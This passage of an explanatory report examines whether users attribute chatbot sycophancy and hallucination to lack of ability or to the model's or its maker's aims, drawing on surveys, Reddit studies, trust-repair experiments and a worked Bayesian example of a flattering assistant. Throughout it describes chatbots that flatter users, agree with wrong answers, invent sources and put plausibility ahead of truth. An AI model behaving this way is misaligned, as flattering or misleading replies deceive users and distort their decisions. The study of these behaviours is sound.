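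*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of forum posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Jessica Dai, a computer scientist who studied three years of Reddit conversations about AI, said in an article carried by Newsday that many people shared "unambiguously positive experiences", such as help making sense of an upsetting social interaction.

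Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) shows that such experiences extend well beyond Reddit. It surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, as 27% of adult internet users do. Of these respondents, 59% agreed that AI gives them the support they need and 55% that it validates their feelings. One wrote that AI is dangerous because it validates almost every feeling or idea. Another wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is good at making them feel that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." This person attributed the apparent care to a commercial purpose, but also wrote that confiding in AI leads to deeper and more meaningful conversations.

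### A question for a broader sample

The same survey comes closest to a broad measure of how users see sycophancy. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed it, asked whether AI ever seems to do any of seven things, and 35% of respondents chose "agree with you too much". The figure was 40% among people aged 18–44 and 23% among older people. It was also higher among heavy users of AI (39%) than among light users (23%). Heavy users were also far more likely than light users to say that AI validates their feelings (72% to 30%), so regular use seems to make people more aware of both the validation and the excessive agreement.

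This suggests that respondents recognised the behaviour, though the question prompted them by naming it. Another answer, that AI seems to want to keep them talking, was chosen by 27% and comes close to naming a motive. But respondents could tick both answers, and the published results don't show how many did. Nobody asked them whether they thought AI agreed with them in order to keep them talking. The list also had no option about a lack of ability, so someone with Dana's view could not have chosen it.

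There appears to be no published survey or experiment that asks a broad sample to choose between causes. One could begin with the candle plan, showing people the £14 cost, the £12 price and the chatbot's praise. It should first ask them to explain the reply in their own words, without mentioning flattery, and then put three questions:

1. Could the chatbot have worked out that the business would lose money? (Yes, no or don't know.)
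2. What best explains its reply? (It did not notice the loss; its maker designed it to please customers; it learned from people who reward praise; the user did not ask for criticism; the reply was reasonable; or something else.)
3. Who, if anyone, is most responsible? (The model, the company, other users, the person who asked or nobody.)

Asking about ability separately would help with the causes that fit neither type. Two people might both say that the chatbot learned from people who reward praise. One who adds that it could have found the loss is giving a values explanation, while one who adds that it could not, because it learned only how to praise, is giving a competence explanation. A survey with only the second question would group these answers together.

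The sample would not have to be very large. Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 people and had a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. Half the respondents could also see the chatbot answer correctly when asked directly whether each box makes a profit. If they chose "designed it to please customers" more often than the other half, seeing that the chatbot could get the answer right would be moving people from Dana's explanation towards Piotr's. A separate group could read about a quarrel between friends instead of a business plan, since subtraction can't expose a bad answer about a quarrel and people may explain it differently.

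## Do users explain hallucination differently from flattery?

People mostly explain hallucination by what a chatbot doesn't know or can't do, whereas most of the causes Reddit users gave for flattery concerned aims. But some people think a chatbot makes things up because it has to give an answer, which would mean it puts answering ahead of accuracy. Nobody appears to have asked the same people to explain both behaviours, so any comparison relies on different groups answering different questions.

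Dana and Piotr could disagree about the trade report the chatbot invented, just as they did about its praise for their candle plan. Dana would say the chatbot didn't know the size of the market. Piotr could agree and still ask why it didn't admit that.

### How engineering students explain hallucination

The most direct evidence comes from students who know more about computers than most lay users. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students at one university three open questions in autumn 2025. The last was "Do you know why LLMs [large language models] hallucinate?" Fifty-two students offered an answer, nine of them with some uncertainty. Five said they didn't know, and six skipped the question.

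Shoufan and Esmaeil sorted the answers into five groups. They did not classify them as competence or values explanations, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Group | Example from a student | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How the model generates text | "they rely on statistical prediction" | Mostly competence, but some students thought the model must always answer |
| Training data | "it is not in its training data" | Competence |
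| General statements about what AI can know | "they don't really understand what they're saying" | Competence |
| Misconceptions | "these codes may have some errors" | Competence |
| Prompting | "prompt is not well-structured and clear" | Competence, limited by the input |

Most students blamed the way models generate text, and over 40% of those comments were about predicting the next word. Twenty comments blamed the training data, and half of those said it has gaps. One student thought people repeat the same mistakes until ChatGPT starts to believe them.

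The misconceptions included blaming a bug in the code and believing that the model searches a database for its answers. Another student thought that hallucination occurs when tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, "get very large". Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that students who believe in the database may expect complete data to end hallucination. But they see merit in some non-technical answers: they regard the comment about a lack of understanding as insightful, and they accept that poor prompts can contribute to errors.

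Several students explained hallucination by both ability and priorities. One wrote that the model hallucinates "mostly because it doesn't know and it has to give an answer". Another had never seen ChatGPT admit that it had no answer, and concluded that it replies "just for the sake of giving me an answer". Both answers resemble the argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues that developers' tests reward guessing.

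None of the students Shoufan and Esmaeil quote mentions a company, its income or a wish to keep customers. This differs from the Reddit discussion of flattery, but the setting may explain some of the difference. The students answered under their own names on a university platform, and the question ended with "Discuss!", like an exam question. At least one had looked the answer up. Engineering students in that setting are likely to describe a mechanism, whatever they think of OpenAI.

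People with less training may see more agency in the same errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research by Rapp and colleagues, who found that novices often took a chatbot's nonsensical answers as signs of independent behaviour rather than simple mistakes. If so, the students' preference for competence explanations may partly reflect their training.

### When sycophancy counts as hallucination

The students also used the word "hallucination" more broadly than researchers do. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked for examples and received 87 comments about things that had gone wrong. Nearly a quarter concerned incorrect or non-existent sources, but a few described a chatbot that contradicted itself, apologised or gave in to the user. One student said that if you show the model a wrong solution, it reworks the problem your way because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". Another student, asked how they recognise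 hallucination, mentioned a chatbot that "agrees with everything you say".

These students use one name for two behaviours that Du and colleagues keep separate. Researchers who survey users about why chatbots hallucinate may therefore collect some explanations of sycophancy without realising it.

The remark that the model "doesn't want to" prove anyone wrong uses the language of motive, while the comments about invented sources mostly describe the error. This is only slight evidence for the expected divide, because it rests on one remark, and people also say that a car "doesn't want to" start without meaning that it has motives.

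Users may confuse the two behaviours because one can follow the other in the same conversation. Suppose a student corrects a hallucinated formula, and the chatbot apologises and adopts the correction. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that the student may think the chatbot has learned something when it has only agreed. If the correction was itself wrong, the conversation contains both a hallucination and a sycophantic answer, but the student may see only one mistake and think it has been fixed.

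### Do people see a false answer as deception?

An older study asked people about false and misleading answers in much more accusatory terms. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States and interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. They take the term "banal deception" from Natale and use it for cases in which a technology leads people to false beliefs because of how they respond to it, without the machine intending anything.

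The survey can't show how many people regard false answers as deception, because the researchers admitted only those who said they had received "deceptive" responses. They also used the word broadly. The most common kind, reported by 53.64% of respondents, was oversimplification. Only 16.36% reported fabricated stories, the kind closest to hallucination. Someone who ticked "outdated information" may not have thought of it as deceptive before taking the survey.

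Asked in the survey who was responsible for misleading answers, 50.45% of respondents chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21.36% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. These figures show whom respondents blamed but not what they thought caused the misleading answers.

The interviews address the cause more directly. Nine of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT isn't conscious, doesn't deceive intentionally and so shouldn't be held responsible. One, an engineer at a robotics company, expressed almost exactly Dana's view: "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." But eight participants held the developers responsible and five the company that runs ChatGPT, with some naming both. Four blamed users, and one blamed only ChatGPT. A chef who blamed users said there was nothing wrong with the machine and that the problem was their own lack of knowledge.

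Only six participants speculated about why ChatGPT gives deceptive answers. Three of them, a solicitor, a marketing manager and a software tester, had the impression that it aims to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are accurate. The robotics engineer suggested that it sometimes misreads words in a prompt, and a student thought its training data might contain errors.

The solicitor and the software tester were also among the nine who said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive on purpose. The two opinions are compatible, because a system can put plausibility ahead of truth without intending to mislead anyone. A researcher who asked only about intent would have counted both people as giving competence explanations, although both described an aim that came before accuracy.

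The interviews are also nearly three years old. One participant complained that ChatGPT was poor at logic and mathematics, and another that its code never ran and that it was "clueless" about anything recent. People could easily attribute a false answer from that system to incompetence. They may find that explanation less convincing when a far more capable model makes something up.

### How hallucination affects trust

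If people regard hallucination as a lack of ability, they might distrust the chatbot only on tasks it does badly. A survey from German-speaking countries offers some support, although it asked about trust and not about causes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) collected written answers online from 192 people between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% knew about hallucination and 68% said they had experienced it.

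Hallucination had not changed their trust, according to 49% of users, while 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some adjusted their trust to the task. One person trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. Others used ChatGPT for everyday questions or to reword their own text, but avoided it for subjects where they couldn't judge the answer.

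People might treat an assistant with uneven skills this way, but that doesn't show that the participants saw ChatGPT's mistakes as failures of competence. Someone who thought OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to bluff would also be more careful with a university essay than with a trivial question. The participants whom Ryser and colleagues quote talk about quality, plausibility and the need to check, and one says that ChatGPT can make mistakes "like a human". None of them accuses the company of putting something else ahead of the truth, but Ryser and colleagues didn't ask them about that.

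Doubts about a chatbot's ability can also spread from one answer to others. Someone who discovers that it invents convincing facts may not know which earlier answers to doubt, whereas someone who finds it bad at pricing can stop asking it about prices. The survey by Ryser and colleagues included an example of a hallucination, and some people learned about the problem from it. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The survey itself therefore caused some of the loss of trust that Ryser and colleagues report.

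People also seem to distinguish between kinds of false statement. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, 162 participants considered a hallucination, a factual error and a biased answer. They were more willing to trust the chatbot to be correct next time after the factual error than after the hallucination (p = 0.0016) or the biased answer. Their willingness did not differ detectably between the hallucination and the biased answer.

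About 18% of responses about the factual error called it minor, and about 12% attributed it to human error, such as unclear input. Participants may have reported lower trust after a hallucination because a made-up fact looks less like an honest slip. They could equally have seen it as a worse failure of ability, because a system that makes up facts may do so again. The question about a correct answer next time measures performance trust, so it can't separate these explanations.

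### Would people say that a chatbot lied?

People are quite willing to call a machine a liar when they know what it believes. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) analysed the answers of 333 people in the United States who read about a hotel receptionist called Ken, described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is accidentally true.

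When the statement was false, 92% of readers said that Ken had lied, whether he was a person or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more of readers thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, and they blamed the robot as much as the human.

These numbers don't apply to hallucination, because the story states what Ken thinks, while nothing in a chatbot's answer citing a nonexistent trade report shows that it "knew" the truth. Kneer's experiment suggests that people would readily call the answer a lie if they believed the chatbot knew the truth. They might believe this more easily about flattery. If Piotr asked directly and the chatbot said at once that each candle box would lose money, he could conclude that it had known this when it praised the plan.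 This is a reason to expect people to call sycophancy lying more often than they do hallucination, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Some readers in Kneer's study may also have faulted Ken for lying even though they didn't think he meant to deceive. When Ken's statement was false, the share of readers who said he lied was about ten percentage points higher than the share who thought he intended to deceive. Kneer reports a reviewer's suggestion that some readers may have seen an "indifferent lie", told without any particular wish to mislead.

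*Robot Deception*, from Neuroscience News, describes another experiment, in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. They disapproved most of a robot that concealed one of its capacities or internal states, more than of one that misled people by lying. People may object more to a machine hiding something about itself than to it saying something false. But deception was also part of this robot's behaviour from the start, so the result is weak evidence about how people judge a chatbot that is simply wrong.

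### Unreliability and sycophancy among Claude users

The largest source of complaints about both behaviours is *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. When asked what worried them, 26.7% raised unreliability and 10.8% raised sycophancy.

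Anthropic defines unreliability by examples such as hallucinations, inaccuracy and fake citations. It defines sycophancy as AI being too permissive or agreeable and encouraging delusions instead of pushing back. Both definitions describe what the AI does but not why. The unreliability category would therefore include both someone who thinks chatbots invent sources because companies penalize them for saying "I don't know" and someone who blames a gap in the training data.

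The quotations show the same problem. A respondent in Brazil had to take photographs to convince the AI that it was wrong, and said "it felt like talking to a person who wouldn't admit their mistake". That is a complaint about character as much as accuracy, but Anthropic uses it to illustrate unreliability. Anthropic illustrates sycophancy by quoting an American who wrote that Claude "should have been more critical of me". We can't tell from the quotation whether Claude failed to see a problem or saw it and avoided mentioning it.

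Claude also sorted the answers and could give each interview several labels, so the same person could be counted under both unreliability and sycophancy. Respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average. If these two concerns were unrelated, about 2.9% of respondents would have raised both, but the actual overlap could be anywhere from zero to 10.8%. The percentages therefore don't necessarily describe separate groups of people, one worried about ability and the other about motives.

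The figures also depend on which text Claude searched and what it searched for. The 26.7% comes from answers to a question about how AI could develop in ways that go against the respondent's vision or values. When Claude searched the whole interview for complaints that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, it found them in 37% of interviews, and most of these people had experienced the problem themselves. A similar search for sycophancy might also have found more than 10.8%.

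Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, so the sample consists of people who use Claude and wanted to talk about AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these participants already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that the interview asked about their hopes first. People who had given up on chatbots because of flattery or false answers would mostly be missing.

Even in a perfect sample, users might mention unreliability more often because it is easier to discover. Shoufan and Esmaeil make this point about their students, who often mentioned invented citations but could also check them easily. Sycophancy about personal matters is much harder to check.

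### Hallucination, bullshit or lying?

People learn to call a chatbot's false answer a "hallucination", and the word itself may suggest a cause. In humans, a hallucination is a fault of perception, in which someone sees or hears something that isn't there. Applied to a chatbot, the word suggests that the system was trying to get things right and malfunctioned, which favours Dana's explanation.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two proposed replacements for the word "hallucination". One is "confabulation", which in people means filling gaps in memory with invented details, usually without meaning to deceive. This word also suggests a lack of ability. The other, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer, is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to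 the truth in order to hide it.

If a model can't tell true statements from false ones, its indifference to truth is also a limit on its ability, and not necessarily a failure of values. The term "bullshit" comes closer to Piotr's explanation if the model has the right answer available but produces something more pleasing, or if its maker rewarded confident guesses over honest doubt.

The word also links hallucination and flattery. A writer for The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, described how ChatGPT cited a study supposedly showing that tweets bring a paper 9% more citations, and then admitted a mistake. The writer would have called this a lie from a person, but hesitated to accuse software of lying deliberately. A bullshitter, the writer says, cares only about persuading or flattering the listener. On that view, the invented trade report and the praise for the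 candle plan have the same cause, since in both cases the chatbot gives an answer the user will like. Someone who thinks of chatbots this way would have no reason to explain the two differently.

The debate over what to call AI's false statements is partly about blame. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, recommends "bullshit" over "hallucination" and warns that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from the people who make and use them. An article in The Conversation argues that ChatGPT can make false statements but cannot lie, because it offers no assurance that what it says is true.

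In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison agrees that the models have no intentions but thinks the public needs a warning it will understand, even if "lie" is strictly the wrong word. Willison also calls the models' problematic behaviours bugs, which are failures of competence. Ordinary users may also use a word for deliberate deceit to describe a failure of competence. A user who says "ChatGPT lied to me" may mean only that it was wrong and sounded sure, so researchers can't infer from the word "lied" that the user thinks the model had a motive.

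No published experiment appears to have shown people the same false answer under different labels and asked whom they blame. Zhan and colleagues asked who was responsible for "deceptive" responses, and half of their respondents held the designers responsible. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked a class of engineering students why "hallucination" happens, and the students wrote about data and prediction. The wording may have contributed to that difference, but so may the question and the sample, so the existing studies can't show how much the label matters.

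## Does the explanation change how far people trust and check the system?

Experiments with people and robots suggest that it does. The same failure usually reduces goodwill more when it looks like a choice than when it looks like a mistake. There is less evidence that the explanation changes what people do next, and almost none of it concerns sycophancy.

### One theft, one success

People judging someone's skill give more weight to a single success than to a single failure, but they do the opposite when judging honesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, but an unskilled one can't do excellent work by accident. A dishonest accountant may behave well while somebody is watching, but people expect an honest one never to embezzle, so one theft can outweigh years of careful bookkeeping.

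This may help explain why Piotr would take one right answer about the £2 loss as proof of ability. But one success is weaker evidence with a chatbot if Dana is right that doing a sum on request and spotting a problem are separate skills.

Kim and colleagues tested what repairs trust after each kind of failure. They asked 200 students to act as managers hiring a tax accountant and showed them a filmed job interview. In it, the recruiter said the candidate had reportedly filed a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others heard that she had understated the income on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

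Apologizing generally worked better than denying when the candidate was accused of ignorance, and denying worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The difference was clearest in ratings of her integrity. It also appeared in whether students would hire her and what duties they would give her, but not in ratings of her competence. Kim and colleagues argue that people accept an apology for a lack of skill because they believe skill can improve, whereas an apology for dishonesty confirms something they think won't change. Fuoli et al. note that later experiments on trust between people found the same pattern.

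In a second experiment, 444 students also learned that an official investigation had found the candidate guilty or innocent. The pattern held on four of the five measures. Students usually trusted her less if her denial turned out to be false, but if she had misfiled deliberately, they mostly rated her no worse for lying about it than for apologising. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, similarly conclude that being guilty of an integrity violation damages trust so much that even a doubtful excuse may help.

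Every version described the same misfiled tax return and changed only the explanation of why the candidate misfiled it. Users can also explain sycophancy in different ways, so a company could benefit if they see it as a technical fault. But doubts about competence and integrity are hard to separate. In a pilot study, accusing the candidate of ignorance also lowered ratings of her integrity, and accusing her of dishonesty also lowered ratings of her competence.

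### Robots that fail and robots that cheat

A robot's failures can also look like incompetence or bad faith. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes a 2021 study in which about 100 people played an online search game with a robot partner. The robot could lose the team 100 points either by picking up a worthless object, which looked like poor performance, or by picking up one that added 100 points to its own score, which looked selfish. After each round, before seeing what the robot had collected, players decided whether to add its score to the team's.

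This design keeps the damage to the team equal, so any difference in trust should come from what people infer about the robot from the failure. Trivedi and colleagues report that people reacted differently to the two failures and that the selfish one had a significant effect on trust, but they call these results preliminary and don't say how large the difference was. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), a later online experiment, found that moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did.

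People may accept a loss to punish a robot that seems to have acted in bad faith. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had 82 people play a shooting game against a robot that promised not to freeze their spaceship and then froze it. The robot said either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!", and then either apologised or denied having done it. At their first opportunity, players were more likely to freeze the robot if it had celebrated, and also if it had denied freezing them. Players gave up points by retaliating, because freezing the robot earned them 58 points on average and the alternative earned 90.

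Denial probably failed here because the players had just seen what the robot did, whereas the students in Kim and colleagues' study had only heard an accusation. A user who still has a flattering reply on the screen is in the same position as the players.

Other research points the opposite way. A US Air Force Research Laboratory report on trust in human and robot teammates (AFRL, 2021) found that failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of benevolence or integrity. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* reports that a failure of ability reduced people's positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while a failure of integrity or benevolence reduced them more when the partner was human. People may expect machines to perform well but not to have morals.

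If so, it matters whom or what people blame. Someone who thinks "it wanted me to like it" is judging a machine and may dismiss this as unimportant. Piotr blames the people who run the company, and the pattern that Kim and colleagues found is a better guide to how people judge other people.

### The same explosion, explained as an error or a choice

The experiment closest to Dana and Piotr's disagreement, reported in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), used a military simulation. In it, 44 students each carried out two virtual missions behind a partner who could detect explosives. Half had a robot partner and half a human one. On each mission, an explosion went off just ahead of them. The partner later said either "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive" or that it had taken the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing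 time. The first explanation is about competence and the second is about values, since the partner put speed ahead of the student's safety.

The students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
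| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose speed | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose speed | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before the students heard any explanation, their ratings of their partner's ability fell about twice as far as the other two ratings. This fits the idea that people first attribute a machine's failure to a lack of ability. However, the students reacted the same way to the human partner, and the partner's only job was to detect explosives.

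The explanation students then heard affected which doubts about their partner remained. Trust in the partner's benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely when students heard about the weak sensor. When they heard that the partner had chosen speed, trust in its benevolence fell further and trust in its integrity hardly changed. Trust in the partner's ability recovered somewhat in both cases, perhaps because some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner that relied on it. The results were similar for robot and human partners.

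The two messages also differed in that only the one about the sensor admitted failure, which Kox and colleagues acknowledge may have made it work as an apology. However, a second-hand report in *When Robots Say No* (2025) points in the same direction. When a navigation robot ignored a person's instructions, blaming outside factors repaired trust best and blaming the robot's integrity repaired it worst.

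The students liked the partner that had chosen speed less, but they were not detectably less willing to take it on another mission. With only 44 people, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that someone can think worse of a system's motives and keep using it.

### What an apology can repair

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on systems that apologise. An apology can soothe the user, show that the system accepts a standard of behaviour, and explain what went wrong. The explanation matters most for trust calibration, which is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability in a given case. Harland and colleagues write that calibration can fail through undertrust, which stops people from using a system that could help them, or overtrust, which makes them rely on it when they shouldn't.

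A system can soothe people without informing them. In one early study that Harland and colleagues cite, an apology made a robot likeable again but did much less to restore its perceived intelligence.

Results with robots are mixed. Kox and colleagues note that some studies support apologies for failures of ability and denials for failures of integrity, while others found the opposite. In Esterwood (2023), *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, a warehouse robot repeatedly brought its human partner the wrong box. After three errors, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored ratings of its ability or integrity, and denials did worst. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that verbal repairs lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that trust falls especially sharply when a robot breaks a promise. Sycophancy is usually a repeated failure, so a chatbot's promise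 to be more critical could reduce trust further if it goes back to flattering.

*Who's Sorry Now*, the main experiment with language models, asked participants to choose between three apologies: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error, and an empathic one that acknowledged its effect on the user. People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the empathic apology after a biased answer and had no clear preference after an invented citation. The explanation for the citation was that the chatbot generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it. That is a competence explanation, and participants had no values explanation to compare it with. The experiment also did not measure whether the apologies restored trust.

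The researchers deliberately excluded flattery because they wanted errors that a user could plausibly detect and a chatbot could successfully repair within a neutral conversation. These conditions make sense for studying apologies, but sycophancy often meets none of them.

Participants also explained how far they thought chatbots control their own actions and are responsible for them. In about 39% of the explanations, they described chatbots as mere code, in 31% they pointed to the humans behind them, and in 30% they said a machine has no consciousness or can't be held to account. People who think this way are unlikely to accuse the model of bad faith, but they could easily accuse its maker.

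### How much of this applies to sycophancy

An explanation of sycophancy protects users only if it changes how far they trust the chatbot and that change affects what they do. Neither step has strong support. Rehani and colleagues found that readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed eager to please, but this was a correlation, and they did not give readers different explanations for the same reply.

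The second step looks weaker still, because people who trust a chatbot less don't always resist it more. In Carro's experiment, some people followed a chatbot that they later called unreliable. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banner and Cheng and colleagues' AI label made people think less of a chatbot without detectably reducing its influence. Neither the banner nor the label gave a cause, so a convincing explanation might reduce its influence more.

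Researchers could test this directly with Kox and colleagues' method. After a chatbot praises the candle plan, they could tell half the users that it had overlooked the costs and the other half that its maker had trained it to please. They could then give everyone a second flawed plan and count how many users do the subtraction, ask a neutral question or accept the praise.

### Two assistants that are right 80% of the time

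We can work out what each explanation gives users reason to do, whatever they actually do. Suppose Dana has a series of yes-or-no questions about running a business. She is 60% sure of her answer to each, and she is right 60% of the time. She tells an assistant each answer and asks whether it agrees.

Dana answers 60% of the questions correctly. Assistant A is right 80% of the time, whether Dana is right or wrong. Assistant B always agrees with her when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so it is also right 80% of the time (60% plus half of the remaining 40%).

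Bayes' rule gives the chance that Dana is right once an assistant has agreed with her:

P(right | agrees) = P(right) × P(agrees | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(agrees | right) + P(wrong) × P(agrees | wrong)]

A agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence from 60% to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 86%. B always agrees when she is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence to only (0.6 × 1) ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%.

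If A disagrees, her confidence that she is right should fall to (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or 27%. If B disagrees, it should fall to zero, because B never contradicts her when she is right.

| | A agrees | A disagrees | B agrees | B disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is right | 48 | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| Dana is wrong | 8 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that Dana is right | 86% | 27% | 75% | 0% |

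To calibrate her trust, Dana needs to know how an assistant's errors depend on what she says, as well as its overall error rate. A company could truthfully advertise either assistant as 80% accurate. If Dana knew only that figure and assumed that the errors had nothing to do with her own opinion, she would treat B like A. She would then be 11 percentage points too confident when B agreed with her, and would still think an answer had a 27% chance of being right after B had shown it to be wrong.

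B's accuracy also depends on who is using it. B would be right 95% of the time for someone who is right 90% of the time, but only 75% of the time for someone who is right half the time. A's accuracy would stay at 80% for both. People who know least about a subject would get the worst answers from B, and an average across all its users would hide this.

Real chatbots sometimes contradict people who are right. If B contradicted Dana 5% of the time when she was right, her confidence would fall to 13% instead of zero when it disagreed, and rise to 74% when it agreed. B's disagreement would still be much more informative than its agreement.

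### Checking the facts or hiding one's view

Users who think a chatbot lacks ability have reason to check its facts and sources, particularly on subjects it handles badly. If they think it wants to please them, they have reason to ask neutral questions and hide their own view, as some Reddit users recommend.

People have an obvious reason to check answers that contradict them. With A, this is a reasonable use of limited time. A is wrong in 12 of its 44 disagreements with Dana and 8 of its 56 agreements, so she would find most of its errors by checking only the disagreements. With B, she would find none that way, because all 20 of its errors are cases where it agreed with her. A user who suspects flattery should therefore check the answers they like, even though that is less natural.

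Checking is also harder than it sounds. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface signs of quality and accepted well-written but wrong answers as credible. Checking each fact can't reveal what a chatbot has left out, either.

Hiding one's view costs almost nothing, but whether it helps depends on why the chatbot agrees. It makes no difference with A, which ignores Dana's opinion anyway. B could have come by its behaviour in two ways:

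- B knows the answer to every question but gives in to half of the people who are wrong. This is close to Piotr's explanation.
- B knows the answer to half of the questions and repeats the user's opinion on the rest. This is closer to Dana's, although an assistant that doesn't know should say so.

Both versions produce the figures in the table, so Dana couldn't tell them apart while she kept giving her opinion. If she asked neutrally, the first version would get all 100 questions right. The second would have the answers to only 50 and, if it guessed at the rest, would get about 25 of those right, for a total of about 75. That is slightly worse than before, because guesses that are right half the time would replace her opinion, which is right 60% of the time. Only an outside source could supply the answers the second version lacks.

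Real chatbots probably combine failures of competence and of values, since changing the instructions in Naveed and Fain's tests recovered many but not all of the right answers. So it makes sense to ask neutrally first and then check whatever matters most.

Neutral wording is harder for a plan than for a yes-or-no question, because pasting in a detailed business plan and asking for an opinion strongly suggests that the plan is the user's own. Dana could say that a stranger had sent her the plan and that she was deciding whether to invest. She could also ask what each box costs, what it earns and what would make the business fail, instead of asking for an opinion.

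### Too much suspicion and too much forgiveness

Either explanation can lead to undertrust or overtrust. A values explanation more obviously risks undertrust, because it is hard to doubt an assistant's honesty on only one subject. If Piotr decided that A was a pure flatterer, he would ignore its agreement and stay 60% confident when he should be 86% confident. If he stopped listening to A entirely, he would get 60 questions out of 100 right, when he could get 80 right by following its answers.

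Ignoring B would be just as harmful. Someone who suspects B of flattery has reason to discount its praise, but also to take its criticism more seriously, since a flatterer has no motive to invent criticism. B's 20 disagreements are the most valuable thing it offers, and a user who decides the chatbot is dishonest and distrusts everything it says would dismiss them along with the compliments.

Suspicion can also lead users to trust criticism too much. A user who has told a chatbot to be ruthless may believe any criticism it gives because it seems honest. But a chatbot that finds fault with everything is no more informative than one that praises everything. If it called all of Dana's answers wrong and she believed it, she would abandon the 60 that were right.

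A competence explanation can also lead to undertrust, if one silly mistake persuades someone that a chatbot is useless. With sycophancy, though, the greater danger is that a user mistakes a systematic bias for an isolated slip and forgives it. People readily accept an apology for a lack of skill, as Kim and colleagues found, partly because they expect the offender to do better next time. Users may likewise forgive a chatbot that says sorry for overlooking the £2 loss, but the apology, which may itself be sycophantic, doesn't retrain the model, and the chatbot may praise the next plan just as much.

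Someone who thinks the errors are random slips may also try to catch them by asking again. If Dana treated a second agreement as an independent opinion from an assistant like A, her confidence would rise from 86% to 96%. But if the assistant is B, and it gives in to her on the same questions every time, the second answer gives her no new evidence and she should still be only 75% sure.

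## What do users ask companies to change?

Users have asked companies for less flattery, more warmth, better answers and a choice of models. These requests don't reliably show what people think went wrong, because someone who doubts a model's ability may ask for the same thing as someone who doubts its maker's motives. People also don't always choose the kind of chatbot they say they want.

If the chatbot praised the candle plan because it couldn't spot the loss, as Dana thinks, the company needs to build a more capable model. That would do little for Piotr, since a more capable model with the same aims might flatter him more convincingly. He has reason to ask the company to stop rewarding the model for winning approval, to disclose what it rewards, or to give him a setting that turns off the flattery. The setting is probably the easiest to provide, but it only helps people who have noticed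 the problem, and Dana wouldn't have used it during the week when she believed the praise.

### The flattering update of April 2025

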